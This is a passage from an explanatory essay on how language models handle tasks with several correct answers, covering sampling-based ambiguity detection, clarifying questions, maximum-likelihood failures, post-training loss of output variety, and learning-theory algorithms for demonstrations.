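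Tamkin and colleagues then tried to teach the skill. They fine-tuned davinci, an OpenAI model that had not been trained on human feedback, on 272 sets of ambiguous examples from four of the tasks. They tested it on the other two, whose features it hadn't seen in fine-tuning. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control model trained on similar sets in which only one feature varied didn't improve. The fine-tuned model couldn't have learned from its training sentences which feature mattered in the new tasks, so it had apparently become better at using later examples to choose between features. The new tasks had the same simple format as the old ones, so it isn't clear how far this would carry over to summaries or code.

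### When every sample agrees

Several methods for improving code assume that a model's answers will vary when a request has several readings. They ask a model for the same program many times, run the resulting programs on the same inputs, and group the ones that behave alike. If there is more than one group, they treat the request as unclear.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that expectation on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems for beginners. They altered each of its 378 problems in three ways, producing one version that is ambiguous, one that lacks a requirement and one that contradicts itself. Three models from 2025 each wrote ten programs for every version. In 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the alteration, all ten programs gave identical outputs on every test input. With 25 programs, the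 range was 23.8% to 61.6%. Qwen3-32B on the ambiguous tasks fell from 73.0% with ten programs to 23.8% with 25, so ten samples missed much of the variation there.

Identical programs can all be right, so Richter and Papadakis also counted the tasks where all ten programs agreed and failed the tests. This happened in 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, against roughly one in ten of the originals. One of the original tasks is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number, but the tests accept only the largest whole number, a restriction missing from the description.

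Not all of these failures are misreadings. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share was 23.0% for ambiguous tasks and 49.7% for contradictory ones. When two requirements conflict, even a careful programmer might follow the wrong one, because the scoring accepts only the behaviour in the original task. The same models agreed on failing programs in 18% to 32% of the unaltered problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and altering those problems made almost no difference. In many of those cases, the model probably understood the problem but used a bad method.

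Agreement among samples is weak evidence partly because the samples are few. If a model follows one reading 95% of the time, ten samples will all follow that reading about 60% of the time. Ten agreeing samples show with 95% confidence only that the other readings have a combined probability below about 26%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering this bound below 1% would take 300 samples per task. For MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten.

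More samples would still measure which reading the model tends to produce, rather than whether the request allows others. A model can strongly favour one reading even when the request allows several, and training can also make its outputs less varied. The spreadsheet tool avoids this problem because it keeps and runs every program that fits the examples, so it can find a cell where their outputs differ even if its ranking strongly favours one program. Sampling a language model ten times is closer to running the tool's top-ranked program ten times, which would never reveal that other programs also fit.

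### Adding an instruction or a better example

An instruction can rule out many candidate tasks at once, including those that no available example would distinguish. If Zorn had said "count the pages in the pictures folder", a learner that understood English would not have needed the slashes.

Instructions and examples can also make up for each other's gaps. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, removed one requirement from each of many coding problems and gave both versions to ten models. The share of correct programs fell by 11.8 percentage points on average on HumanEval, where each problem has only a short description, and by 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench problems also list input limits, describe the formats and include several sample pairs with explanations, so models could often recover the missing requirement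 from the rest of the problem.

Akli and colleagues also argue that a more detailed instruction can mislead a model. One problem asks for the shortest distance needed to visit every city on a road network and states that no road is longer than 10⁹. Given this limit, a model subtracted the length of the longest single road, rather than the longest path, from a total and got 14 instead of 11. Without the limit, it wrote a correct program. The researchers think the large number led the model to the wrong method.

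The wider evidence for this effect is weak. Each model wrote only one program per version of a problem, so any rewording might have changed some answers from wrong to right. Akli and colleagues emphasise the 27 problems on which at least two models did better after a requirement was removed. But the ten models made 294 such improvements across about 1,050 problems. If those improvements were spread at random, about 30 problems would have improved for two or more models.

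Well-chosen examples also narrow the choice faster than random ones. If someone can always find an input on which half of the remaining rules output X and half output Y, ten examples are enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to one, whereas random examples took fifteen. The saving is far larger when two rules differ only on rare inputs, because one such input is enough to tell them apart and random examples might not include one for years. Gulwani and colleagues describe a version of this for users who want a reusable program. The tool constructs an input on which two programs that fit the examples so far behave differently, then prompts the user for the right output.

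To choose such an example, the user has to know which rules still fit the existing ones. The spreadsheet tool can compute this within its own small programming language. Someone writing examples for a language model has to guess which wrong rules it might follow, and few people would think of counting slashes. The user must also know the right output for the new input. This is easy for a phone number, but a new example would not have helped Alex, the participant in Ought's prize who couldn't decide what the prerequisites of a concept should be.

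### Asking the user

A question about a general preference can cover what would otherwise take many examples. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments using language models to question people. Their example is a reader who says she enjoys articles about tennis. She may follow the professional circuit or want to improve her serve, and a few sample articles might not show whether she would also enjoy tennis satire.

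In a study of 388 people, GPT-4 interviewed some participants for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some of those asked about articles labelled examples instead. GPT-4 then estimated how each person would answer new cases. Its estimates were more accurate after interviews than after written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and interviews did better in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than labelled examples. The study was too small to establish a difference for the bread question. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

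In the email task, the written paragraphs led to slightly worse estimates than having no information about the person. This may be noise, but some people wrote rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". Examples and instructions both assume that the user has a settled task in mind, but this participant seems to have worked it out only when a case came up.

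A model also has to detect when a question is needed. Richter and Papadakis simulated a method in which GPT-4.1-mini generates a question only if its sample programs behave differently. A second model, given the intended behavior, answered as the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised correct answers from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. In 23.0% of these tasks, every sample was wrong in the same way, so the method returned a wrong program without a question. Some of the questions it did generate were of little use. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists and not about the error they share.

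One way to reduce this ambiguity is to decide in advance what a request should specify. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) had language models develop checklists of what a good request for a given kind of task should state. Their checklist for the Python problems includes whether a function changes the list it receives, whether order matters, and what happens at the ends of a range. It also calls for one to three extra examples that settle tricky cases.

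Without any changes to the prompts, GPT-4.1-mini solved 33.9% of the MBPP tasks with missing requirements. Automatic tools that improved the prompt without new information from a user reached at most 37.8%. When a second model rewrote the requests, the figure was 49.7% without the checklist and 87.6% with it. The original, complete descriptions gave 77.0%.

However, the model that rewrote the requests could see the reference answer, which stood in for what a user knows. The researchers told it not to give the solution away and rejected rewrites that copied too much, but they acknowledge that this filter could miss a paraphrase. Scores higher than those for the complete descriptions may mean that the descriptions also had gaps, as the researchers believe, or that parts of the solution had leaked into the requests. The researchers inspected the checklists by hand and found no answers in them,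 but answers could also have leaked through the rewritten requests.

Richter and colleagues also gave the checklist to the model that was solving the problems, so it could ask for missing information. Over ten turns of conversation, this raised the success rate on the incomplete tasks by about 33 points. Because the questions came from a list, the model could ask about order or empty inputs even when all its samples would have agreed. The users were simulated and could find every answer in a finished solution, whereas a real user who had never considered whether order matters would have to decide on the spot.

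## What does training do when one input has several correct outputs?

When an input has several correct outputs, as the Mill Bridge story does, demonstrations of the same task can disagree. What a model learns from such data depends on the loss and the form of the model, both of which its developers choose. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the demonstrations, and training tries to reduce it. The form of the model limits the predictions it can express.

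### Averaging two correct numbers

Suppose the correct outputs for an input are −1 and +1, and each appears in half of the demonstrations. The model has to predict a single number a, and the loss is the squared distance between a and the demonstrated output. The average loss is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The average loss is smallest at a = 0, where it equals 1. A model that always predicted +1 would be right every time, but its average loss would be 2. Training therefore leads to a wrong answer that nobody demonstrated. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, every prediction from −1 to +1 has an average loss of 1, so the correct answers do only as well as 0.

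*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) showed that a flexible network trained on squared error with enough data approaches the average of the outputs paired with each input. Averaging is useful when an input has one correct output and the demonstrations differ only by random measurement error, because it removes the error, but it fails when several different outputs are correct.

Bishop's main example was a robot arm with two segments. The joint angles determine the hand's position, but the arm can often reach a point in two ways, with the elbow up or down. He trained a network on 1,000 random examples to predict the angles from the hand's position. Where both solutions existed, the network averaged them. The average of elbow up and elbow down is a straight arm, so the hand went to the outer edge of its reach instead of the target.

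His solution was to have the network describe a probability distribution over outputs instead of predicting one output. A mixture density network produces several bell curves for each input, and for each curve it predicts a centre, a width and a weight. The probability density of an output t for an input x is

p(t | x) = α₁(x) φ₁(t | x) + … + αₘ(x) φₘ(t | x)

where each φ is a bell curve and each α is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Maximum likelihood then sets all these quantities. In the example with −1 and +1, the network can put one narrow curve at each number and give both a weight of ½. A user who needs a single answer takes the centre of the curve with the largest weight. On the robot arm, whose full length was 1, this cut the typical error in the position of the hand from 0.0578 to 0.0053.

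The developer has to allow at least as many curves as there are separate answers, although Bishop found that extra curves did little harm. The user also has to choose one curve, because the average of the whole distribution is still 0.

Bishop also showed that minimising squared error amounts to maximum likelihood for a model with only one bell curve of fixed width. Both of his networks were therefore trained by maximum likelihood. The first failed because it could not represent two separate answers.

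### Mixing two correct phrases

Language models predict probabilities, so they do not average "yes" and "no" into something in between. They can still fail if the form of the model is too restrictive. Suppose people asked to name a large American city answer "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A model that predicts the two words independently will learn that the first word is "New" or "Los" with probability ½ each, and that the second is "York" or "Angeles" with probability ½ each. Both predictions are correct, but the model will produce "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" a quarter of the time each, so half of its answers will mix the two cities.

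Gu, Bradbury and colleagues ran into this problem in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) when they tried to make translation faster. Most translation systems were autoregressive, producing each word from the source sentence and the words already written. This is slow because the words must be produced one at a time. Gu and colleagues built a system that produced all the words at once and took 39 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 408 for the word-by-word version.

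"Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke", "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". A system that chooses each word independently and allows the two longer translations must also allow "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". It works like a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what their colleagues have chosen. In practice, one such system often repeated words, and its translation of a sentence about wheelchairs contained "Stühle Stühle" ("chairs chairs").

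An autoregressive model avoids the mixing because it calculates the probability of the second word after it has chosen the first:

p("New York") = p("New") × p("York" after "New") = ½ × 1 = ½

The probability of "Angeles" after "New" is zero. Any distribution over sentences can be written as a product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so a sufficiently flexible autoregressive model can learn every correct translation without mixing parts of different ones.

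Gu and colleagues wanted to keep the speed, so they had their system first plan how many German words to produce for each English word. This ruled out some mixtures, but not those of "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", which both use two words for "thank" and none for "you". So they also trained an autoregressive model on the original translations, had it translate every training sentence, and used its outputs as the new targets. Such a model translates "Thank you" the same way every time. The new targets raised the fast system's score by about 5 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new targets were worse translations than the originals, but the system learned more from them because they were consistent.

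The same problem affects diffusion language models, a newer type that can fill in several missing words at once. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives the example of "New City", a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City". In an example from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a model has to answer with either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", and its most likely answer is "Harry Wars".

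### The loss of a perfect model

Now suppose that an input has 20 correct phrasings, that the demonstrators use them equally often, and that an autoregressive model has learned this perfectly. It gives each phrasing a probability of 1/20. Its log loss, the average negative log-likelihood of a demonstration, is

−log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits

No model can do better on this data, because nobody can predict which of the 20 phrasings a demonstrator will use. An arithmetic task with one correct answer, always written the same way, would have a minimum loss of zero. So a high loss may mean only that a task has many correct answers.

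A lower loss also does not necessarily mean better answers. The table compares the perfect model with one that strongly favours a single phrasing and one that spreads its probability evenly but gives a wrong answer a tenth of the time.

| Model | Probability of each correct phrasing | Loss (bits) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model of the data | 5% | 4.32 | 0% |
| Model with a favourite | 81% for one, 1% for each of the others | 6.33 | 0% |
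| Careless model | 4.5% | 4.47 | 10% |

The model that sometimes makes mistakes has a much lower loss than the model that favours one phrasing and never makes a mistake. Log loss penalises a model for assigning low probability to any phrasing that demonstrators use, even if users would be satisfied with the others.

Loss is nevertheless a reasonable guide early in training. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared small models during pretraining. All seven versions with a lower loss than the baseline also had higher average accuracy on five tests, although the version with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. The connection seems to weaken later. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between accuracy and perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with log loss, among models trained further after pretraining. In *The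 Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned with a method that protects private data often wrote text with lower perplexity than a model fine-tuned without it, but made more factual errors.

Log loss also explains why models pick up a demonstrator's style. Suppose a writer begins nine out of ten summaries with the name of a place. A model that gives this opening a 50% probability has a loss of 1 bit for that choice, while a model that has learned to give it 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits. Learning this harmless habit therefore reduces the loss by 0.53 bits per summary. If the model also gives a 5% probability to false summaries, eliminating all of them reduces the loss by only 0.07 bits, about a seventh as much.

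Some habits of language models fit this account less well. When given little direction, many models write stories about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) searched the published training data of the model OLMo 3 for 11 unusual words typical of these stories. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining (roughly 4%) contained any of the words, but those stories had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote. If the model had simply matched its demonstrations, it would have used these words about as rarely as the training stories did.

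### How varied are trained models?

A model that minimised log loss perfectly would be as varied as the people who wrote its demonstrations. The language models people use are usually less varied. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 requests that people would answer in different ways, such as "Tell me a riddle". They sampled ten answers to each request from 20 models and counted how many were meaningfully different. A story with the same plot and new character names did not count as different. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the requests, and their answers were more varied than those of most models.

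Smaller models tended to give more varied answers. Llama 3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters, averaged 6.74 different answers out of ten, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 3.20. But some of the small model's different answers were poor, and it scored lower than GPT-4o on a measure that combined variety with quality (2.81 against 3.27). The classifier that grouped the answers agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, so the counts are approximate.

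Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen returned exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

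These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues gave a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those mostly concern unrelated subjects. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests that some repetition is real. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

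The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rare ones. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, and in 80.5% of 750 answers from newer models. These results correct the two-group description but leave little doubt that the answers were repetitive.

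### Which stage of training reduces variety?

NoveltyBench and *Artificial Hivemind* compare finished models, so they can't show which part of training is responsible. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared a model before and after its developers turned it into an assistant. On 200 questions, ten samples from the pretrained Qwen3-14B fell into 9.26 groups on average, and ten from the assistant fell into 3.58. But the assistant had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

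Because the developers of Olmo 3 published copies of the model from every training stage, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate the effects of the stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They took 16 outputs per request on 15 kinds of task and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. One version of the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and another answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

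| Version | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

For the reasoning version, nearly all the loss of variety came from training on demonstrations. Two other language models had written those demonstrations, while the direct-answer version also learned from a broader set of sources. Preference training had only a small effect on the reasoning version, but this doesn't show that it is harmless, because there was little variety left to remove. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the data either, because the direct-answer version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version and regained some of the lost variety.

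Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on answers from thousands of people. They compared how often two answers from a model to the same question match with how often two people's answers do. On three large social surveys, three of the four models' answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's before fine-tuning. After enough fine-tuning, all four models were close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started with too much variety and others with too little, and fine-tuning brought both closer to the human level.

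The two results are compatible because maximum likelihood moves a model towards the variety in its demonstrations, which is wide if thousands of people wrote them and narrow if two language models did. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the chance that two of the model's outputs match can be from the chance that two demonstrations match. The difference is at most the square root of the excess loss, measured with natural logarithms. This bound is loose. In the example with 20 phrasings, two random demonstrations match 5% of the time, but two outputs from a model whose loss is only 0.01 above the minimum could match up to 15% of the time.

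Preference training has a different target. In a standard version described by Skobelev and colleagues, the ideal model multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If two summaries begin equally probable, their rewards differ by 0.3 and β is 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up about 20 times as probable as the other. A slight preference can therefore almost eliminate an acceptable alternative, and more data will not restore it. Skobelev and colleagues also cite research showing that raters tend to prefer conventional wording even among equally correct responses.

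Other evidence suggests that preference training is more responsible for the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues found large losses at both stages, so the effect of each stage probably depends on the model and its data.

### When does reduced variety matter?

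If any correct answer will do, a model can return the same one every time without harm. Someone who needs a function to sort a list doesn't benefit from seeing other ways to write it. Some of the variety that training removes is also made up of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct outputs. The share was less than 10% on HumanEval, where most of the lost programs were wrong, but 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, the test of formatting rules.

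Even when only one answer is needed, variety can help if someone can check several attempts. On HumanEval, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 solved more problems than the direct-answer version on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but fewer when one correct attempt out of 16 was enough (95.7% against 98.2%). Agreement among answers can also reinforce an error. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered accuracy because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

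Reduced variety is a failure when the user wants a range. A couple choosing a name for their café needs ten different ideas, and a researcher simulating a survey needs the minority opinions as well as the common one. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that evaluators should decide which differences matter for each kind of task before they measure variety. For some tasks, no single output can reveal the failure. Any number from 1 to 20 is a valid roll of a twenty-sided die, but a model that answers 14 every time is useless for simulating rolls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly at random gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

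The results for fiction are less clear-cut. On story prompts, the finished versions of Olmo 3 were much less varied than the pretrained model, but a judge model chose their stories more than 97% of the time. A finished version is better for a reader who wants one story, but not for a magazine that receives hundreds of its stories.

Users can recover some of the variety by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues got more distinct answers when they kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, and Schaeffer and colleagues also increased variety by changing the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training cannot solve the problem alone. But the change they tested, switching off the model's written reasoning, doesn't tell the model that the user wants a range of answers.

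## Can a learner shown one correct answer per input learn to answer correctly?

Maximum likelihood pushes a model to match how often demonstrators choose each correct answer. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of theorists studied the easier goal of giving any correct answer. They asked when a learner can succeed at this from demonstrations alone, how many demonstrations it needs, and whether it will succeed if trained by maximum likelihood.

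### The problem and two assumptions

In Joshi and colleagues' setup, an unknown rule assigns a set of correct answers to every question. The learner receives m questions drawn at random, each with one answer from its correct set, and must then give any correct answer to new questions from the same source. The learner's error is the probability that its answer to a new question is wrong, and it succeeds if this error is at most some small number ε. Nobody grades the learner's own answers during training. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way, including giving the same sort of answer every time.

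A learner shown one correct answer per question can't learn to answer new questions correctly without some assumption that connects them to the ones it has seen. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator, the source of the answers, is simple, meaning that the learner has a list of possible demonstrators, each specifying how probable every answer is, and the list includes the real one. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule of correctness is simple, so the learner has a list of possible rules that includes the true one. For solutions to mathematics problems, their assumption requires only a model of what makes a solution correct, while the usual one requires a model of how particular students write.

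Either list can be enormous, because the number of demonstrations needed depends on the logarithm of its length. For example, suppose a neural network with N parameters scores the answers, and each parameter takes 32 bits. There are at most 2³²ᴺ such networks, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is only 32N.

When every demonstration is correct, assuming a short list of possible rules is weaker than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. Joshi and colleagues convert any list of demonstrators into a list of rules at most as long, by counting an answer as correct whenever the demonstrator might give it. The reverse conversion can produce a vastly longer list. For example, one rule might accept three answers to each of 100 questions. On each question, a demonstrator could use all three answers equally often, split evenly between two, or always give the same one, which makes seven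 possibilities. The rule is therefore compatible with 7¹⁰⁰ demonstrators, which is more than 10⁸⁴, even before counting those who use some answers more than others.

For the same reason, a learner can answer perfectly without being able to copy its demonstrator. Suppose there are 2,000 questions, "yes" and "no" are both correct for all of them, and the demonstrator chose a fixed answer to each by tossing a coin. A learner that knows both answers are always correct needs no demonstrations to answer correctly. But after 1,000 demonstrations it has seen at most half of the questions, and it can only guess the demonstrator's answers to the rest.

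Some users, such as the researcher simulating a survey, do want the demonstrators' distribution. Joshi and colleagues reply that where people disagree, a model should arguably give a fuller answer that reflects its uncertainty. Such an answer would suit someone who asks a chatbot a contested question, but it wouldn't help the survey researcher.

### Two failures of maximum likelihood

If the demonstrator is on a short list, maximum likelihood works well. Joshi and colleagues show that its error falls in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length, divided by m, and that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. Maximum likelihood succeeds by learning to imitate the demonstrator, so the proof doesn't apply when only the rule is simple.

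Their simplest counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rules. One rule accepts only 0 for every question, and the other accepts both answers. The first rule is the true one, so every demonstration shows 0. Both rules fit the demonstrations, however many there are.

Maximum likelihood also needs a set of models to choose from, and the natural set is every model whose answers all satisfy one of the two rules. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely questions and 1,000 demonstrations. One model in the set answers 0 to the demonstrated questions and 1 to all the others. It satisfies the lenient rule and gives every demonstrated answer a probability of 1, so no model has a higher likelihood. But if the other rule is the true one, its accuracy is at most 1%. Always answering 0 would have been correct under both rules.

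The model that always answers 0 has the same maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that some maximum-likelihood solution fails, and that likelihood does not favor a correct solution over it. A neural network trained on thousands of zeros would almost certainly answer 0 to the next question, because the same parameters determine its answers to all questions. That correct answer comes from the network's architecture and the way training searches for a solution.

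One might try to prevent this failure by allowing only one model per rule, which chooses evenly among all the answers that the rule accepts. There are then as few models as rules. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail too, even when there is only one question. Suppose rule A accepts 10 answers, rule B accepts 11, and the two rules have a single answer in common. Rule B is true, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. After m demonstrations, the likelihoods are

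model for rule A: (1/10)ᵐ

model for rule B: (1/11)ᵐ

Maximum likelihood selects rule A, because a model that spreads its probability over fewer answers gives each one more. After 100 demonstrations, the likelihood of rule A's model is about 14,000 times that of the other. That model then picks uniformly at random from rule A's ten answers, nine of which are wrong. Longer lists of answers can bring its accuracy arbitrarily close to zero. Here too there was a safe answer, the only one the demonstrator ever gave.

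This failure depends on the models assuming that the demonstrator chooses evenly among the correct answers when it doesn't. If the demonstrator did choose evenly among rule B's 11 answers, ten of them would be impossible under rule A, and the first of those to appear would eliminate rule A. A language model isn't restricted to even choices, so if it saw the same answer to the same question a hundred times, it would learn to give that answer.

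These theorems show that fitting the demonstrations well doesn't guarantee correct answers to new questions when only the rule is known to be simple. They don't show that fine-tuned language models fail in practice. Joshi and colleagues leave open when their approach would do better than ordinary fine-tuning, and how much a model's pretraining already contributes.

### Voting among the rules

A learner with a list of rules can do better by looking for an answer that many of them accept. The simplest method is a majority vote. The learner discards every rule that rejects a demonstration, then answers each new question with the answer that the largest number of remaining rules accept. In the example with 0 and 1, it answers 0, which wins by two votes to one.

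Joshi and colleagues analyse such methods in a setting where the learner answers a series of questions and sees one correct answer after each. The learner is never told whether its own answer was right, and if that answer differs from the one shown, both may be correct.

Majority vote makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, where |R| is the number of rules. When the learner is wrong, the true rule rejects its answer, so at least one remaining rule didn't vote for it. The demonstrated answer has no more votes than the learner's, so at least one remaining rule rejects the demonstration, and the learner discards that rule. With 1,024 rules, the bound is 1,023 mistakes.

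The actual number of mistakes can come close to that order of magnitude. Joshi and colleagues prove that for some lists of 2d rules the vote makes at least d − 1 mistakes, which is 511 for 1,024 rules. In one such list, every question has two possible answers, a and b, and the true rule accepts only b. The other 1,023 rules accept both answers, except that on each question a different pair of them accepts only a. On the first question, a has 1,023 votes and b has 1,022, so the learner answers a and is wrong. The demonstration shows b, which eliminates only the two rules that rejected it. On the second question, a wins by 1,021 votes to 1,020, and the learner keeps making the same mistake until it has eliminated all 511 pairs.

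The true rule is outvoted every time, even though the learner's answer to every question so far has been wrong under that rule. Joshi and colleagues improve the method by giving such rules more influence. Their algorithm starts with a weight of 1 for every rule and does the following for each question.

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the rules that accept it, and give the answer with the largest total.
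2. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer.
4. Leave the weight of every rule that accepts both answers unchanged.

The doubling hedges against a mistake the learner can't detect. If its answer was wrong, the true rule is among those whose weight it doubles.

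On the list with a and b, the learner still gets the first question wrong, and the true rule's weight rises to 2. On the second question, the two answers are tied at 1,021. If the learner chooses a, it makes a second mistake, the true rule's weight rises to 4, and b has the larger total from then on. If it chooses b, more ties follow, but it can wrongly choose a in only one of them before b always has the larger total. The learner therefore makes at most two mistakes, compared with 511 for the majority vote.

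For any list of rules, the algorithm makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, which is 10 for 1,024 rules. The proof takes only a few lines. After any question, let

- D be the total weight of the rules that accept the demonstration but not the learner's answer,
- L be the total weight of the rules that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstration,
- B be the total weight of the rules that accept both.

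The learner chose the answer with the largest total, so L + B is at least D + B, and therefore L is at least D. Doubling adds D to the total weight of all rules. Setting weights to zero removes L plus the weight of any rules that accept neither answer. The total weight therefore never grows, so it never exceeds its starting value of |R|.

The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero. Its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which can't be more than the total:

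2ᴹ ≤ |R|, so M ≤ log₂|R|

This bound doesn't depend on how many answers a question has or how many of them are correct. It also holds no matter how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

To use the algorithm on a fixed set of demonstrations, the learner goes through them once and saves a copy of its weights before each question. It answers each new question with one of these copies, picked at random. Each copy was tested on a question that had not affected its weights, and the copies made at most 10 mistakes in total. With 1,000 randomly drawn demonstrations, the expected error is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published a similar method in 2007 for the more general problem of learning a sequence of actions from an expert. The newer algorithm needs only one pass through the data, and its guarantee improves faster with more data when the demonstrations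 are all correct.

The algorithm is impractical as a replacement for fine-tuning. As described, it stores a weight for each rule, and even a network with ten 32-bit parameters gives about 10⁹⁶ rules. It also has to search all possible answers for the one with the largest total weight. Joshi and colleagues imagine simplified versions that could run on real models, but don't say which list of rules those versions should use.

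### Full sets, verdicts and demonstrations

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with two other kinds of feedback. The learner might see the full set of correct answers for each training input, or it might propose an answer and be told whether it is correct, as it would be by a proof verifier. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework in which a learner must, with high probability, reach a low error from a finite number of examples. Unlike the bounds above, the paper's results also cover infinite lists of rules, but they mostly assume that no input has more than some fixed number ℓ of correct answers.

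One of their examples shows how much a demonstration can leave out. There are three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3, and every input has two correct ones. Under the first kind of rule, 1 is always correct, together with either 2 or 3 depending on the input, and the list contains one such rule for every way of assigning 2s and 3s to the inputs. It also contains one exceptional rule, under which 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. The table shows four inputs under one rule of the first kind and under the exceptional rule, with a demonstrator who never shows 1.

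| Input | Correct if 1 is always right | Correct if 1 is never right | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 |

One verdict on a proposed answer would be enough for the learner to avoid all later mistakes. It proposes 1 for input A, then answers 1 to every later input if the verdict is "correct" and 2 otherwise. Seeing the full set of correct answers for one input would be just as useful.

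The demonstrations are correct under both rules, so they don't help the learner choose between them. Suppose the exceptional rule is true with probability 1/3, and a fair coin toss determines each input's 2 or 3. For a new input E, the answer 1 is wrong if the exceptional rule is true, which has probability 1/3. The answer 2 is wrong only if the rule is of the first kind and the coin toss gave 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The answer 3 is also wrong with probability 1/3. So whatever the learner does, it gets a third of new inputs wrong on average, even after a million demonstrations.

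This doesn't contradict the bound of log₂|R|. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ + 1 rules, so the bound allows at least n mistakes, one for every input. With infinitely many inputs, the list of rules is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the number of mistakes.

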